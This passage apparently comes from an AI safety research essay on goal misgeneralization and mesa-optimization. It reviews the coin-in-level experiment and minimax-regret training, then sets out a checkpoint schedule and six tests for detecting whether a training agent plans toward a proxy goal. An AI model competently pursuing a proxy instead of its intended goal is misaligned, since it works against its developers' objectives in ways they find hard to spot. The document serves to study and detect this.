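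Langosco and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralization can happen without mesa-optimization and that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. Their agents were feedforward networks, and nobody showed that these networks searched. Someone assessing a training run therefore needs evidence about the agent's goal even while it is disputed whether the agent searches.

In the same experiment, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) develops this idea. Ordinary training maximises average return, so rare situations that distinguish the true goal from a proxy have little influence. The paper's method instead minimises the agent's worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the return the agent gets and the best return available.

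A level in which the agent runs past the coin has high regret, so it counts however rare it is. The paper proves that an approximate solution to this problem is robust to goal misgeneralization, while training on average return is not if the situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are rare enough. In the experiments, current regret-based methods did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents that had learned the wrong goal.

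### A procedure for a training run

The following procedure applies these distinctions to an agent in training. It assumes that the developers can save copies of the network, run it in modified environments and change its activations.

**Record the losses before training starts.** For each loss, write down:

- what it predicts, how far ahead, and whether it receives the action as an input
- its weight and the data it uses, including any rebalancing
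- which layers its gradient reaches, and whether the policy reads those layers
- whether its output could serve as an evaluation of outcomes

The critic counts as a prediction task, even though developers seldom list it as an auxiliary loss. For a language model, so do pretraining and any later stage of prediction. During training, it helps to log the prediction error separately for actions the agent takes often and rarely, and for one step and several steps ahead, because the total loss can fall while the model stays useless for comparing unusual actions.

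If the budget allows, it is worth training a second agent as a control, with the same heads behind a stop-gradient. Without this control, the tests below can't show that the losses made the agent plan earlier.

**Researchers should save copies of the network most often at the beginning of training.** In a run of 2 billion steps, the first of ten evenly spaced copies would come at 200 million, when most of the DRC's planning effect had already appeared. Starting at 1 million steps and doubling the count each time gives seven copies by 64 million and eleven by 1,024 million. Researchers should also save the final network, and a copy before and after any change to the losses, the tasks or the computation available before each action. For a language model, these include copies at the end of pretraining and of each later stage. If a result changes sharply between two copies, they should repeat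 that part of training and save more often.

Each copy goes through the tests in the same order, starting with those that need the fewest resources. A negative result in one test is not a reason to skip the others.

1. Train a probe on the layers that the policy reads, and check whether it can predict the results of actions the agent wouldn't choose. Compare it with a probe on an untrained network.
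2. Give the agent thinking steps on unfamiliar levels. For a language model, vary the amount of reasoning it may write before it acts.
3. Look for a represented plan, change it, and see whether the agent follows the new plan more often than it does after a random change.
4. Look for two competing plans at the same time. Lower the evaluation of the preferred one and see whether the agent switches to the other.
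5. Change the evaluation without touching the plan. In Sokoban, one could alter the activations that mark a target so that they mark an empty square instead. A network that searches for ways to reach its objective should work out a new route to that square.
6. Put the agent in environments that separate the reward from likely proxies, as moving the coin did. Record where the agent goes, and what the critic and any reward head predict along the way.

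The third and fifth tests are easy to confuse. In the third, the researchers supply the new route, so an agent that only stores plans could pass. In the fifth, they supply only a new destination, and the agent has to find the route itself. The fifth test is therefore closest to the definition of a mesa-optimizer. It is also the hardest to run, because the researchers must know which activations hold the evaluation.

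| Result | Change in concern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error is low, but only in a side branch | Little | The policy may have no access to the model |
| The policy's layers contain a model that is accurate for rare actions | Up slightly | A costly part of a planner is in place |
| The designer's own search starts to help when it uses the model | Up slightly | The model has passed the payoff threshold for that planner |
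| Thinking steps help, and changing the plan redirects the agent | Up | The agent plans, though perhaps without search |
| Changing the evaluation produces a new plan | Up considerably | The agent probably searches for ways to reach an objective |
| The agent competently pursues a proxy in the separating environments | Up considerably, with or without search | The agent has the wrong goal and the ability to pursue it |
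| Planning starts at the same time with and without the losses | Down for the losses, unchanged for the agent | Something else determines when planning appears |
| The agent pursues the intended goal in many new separating environments | Down | The tested proxies are less likely to be its goal |
| Thinking steps don't help | Down only slightly | The agent may plan within one move or already take extra time |

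The results should raise the most concern when they occur together. An agent that plans towards a proxy is harder to deal with than one that plans towards the intended goal or one that follows a proxy by habit, because it can find new ways to reach the proxy. The sixth test should therefore continue after the agent starts to plan, even if earlier copies passed it. A copy without planning may have reached the intended goal by habit, while the planner that develops later may evaluate its plans with a critic that learned something different.

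If the agent pursues a proxy, the developers can add situations where the proxy and the reward differ and resume training from a copy saved before planning appeared. They should then repeat the sixth test in different environments, because an agent that has learned about misplaced coins may have picked up another proxy that matches the reward in every level it has seen.
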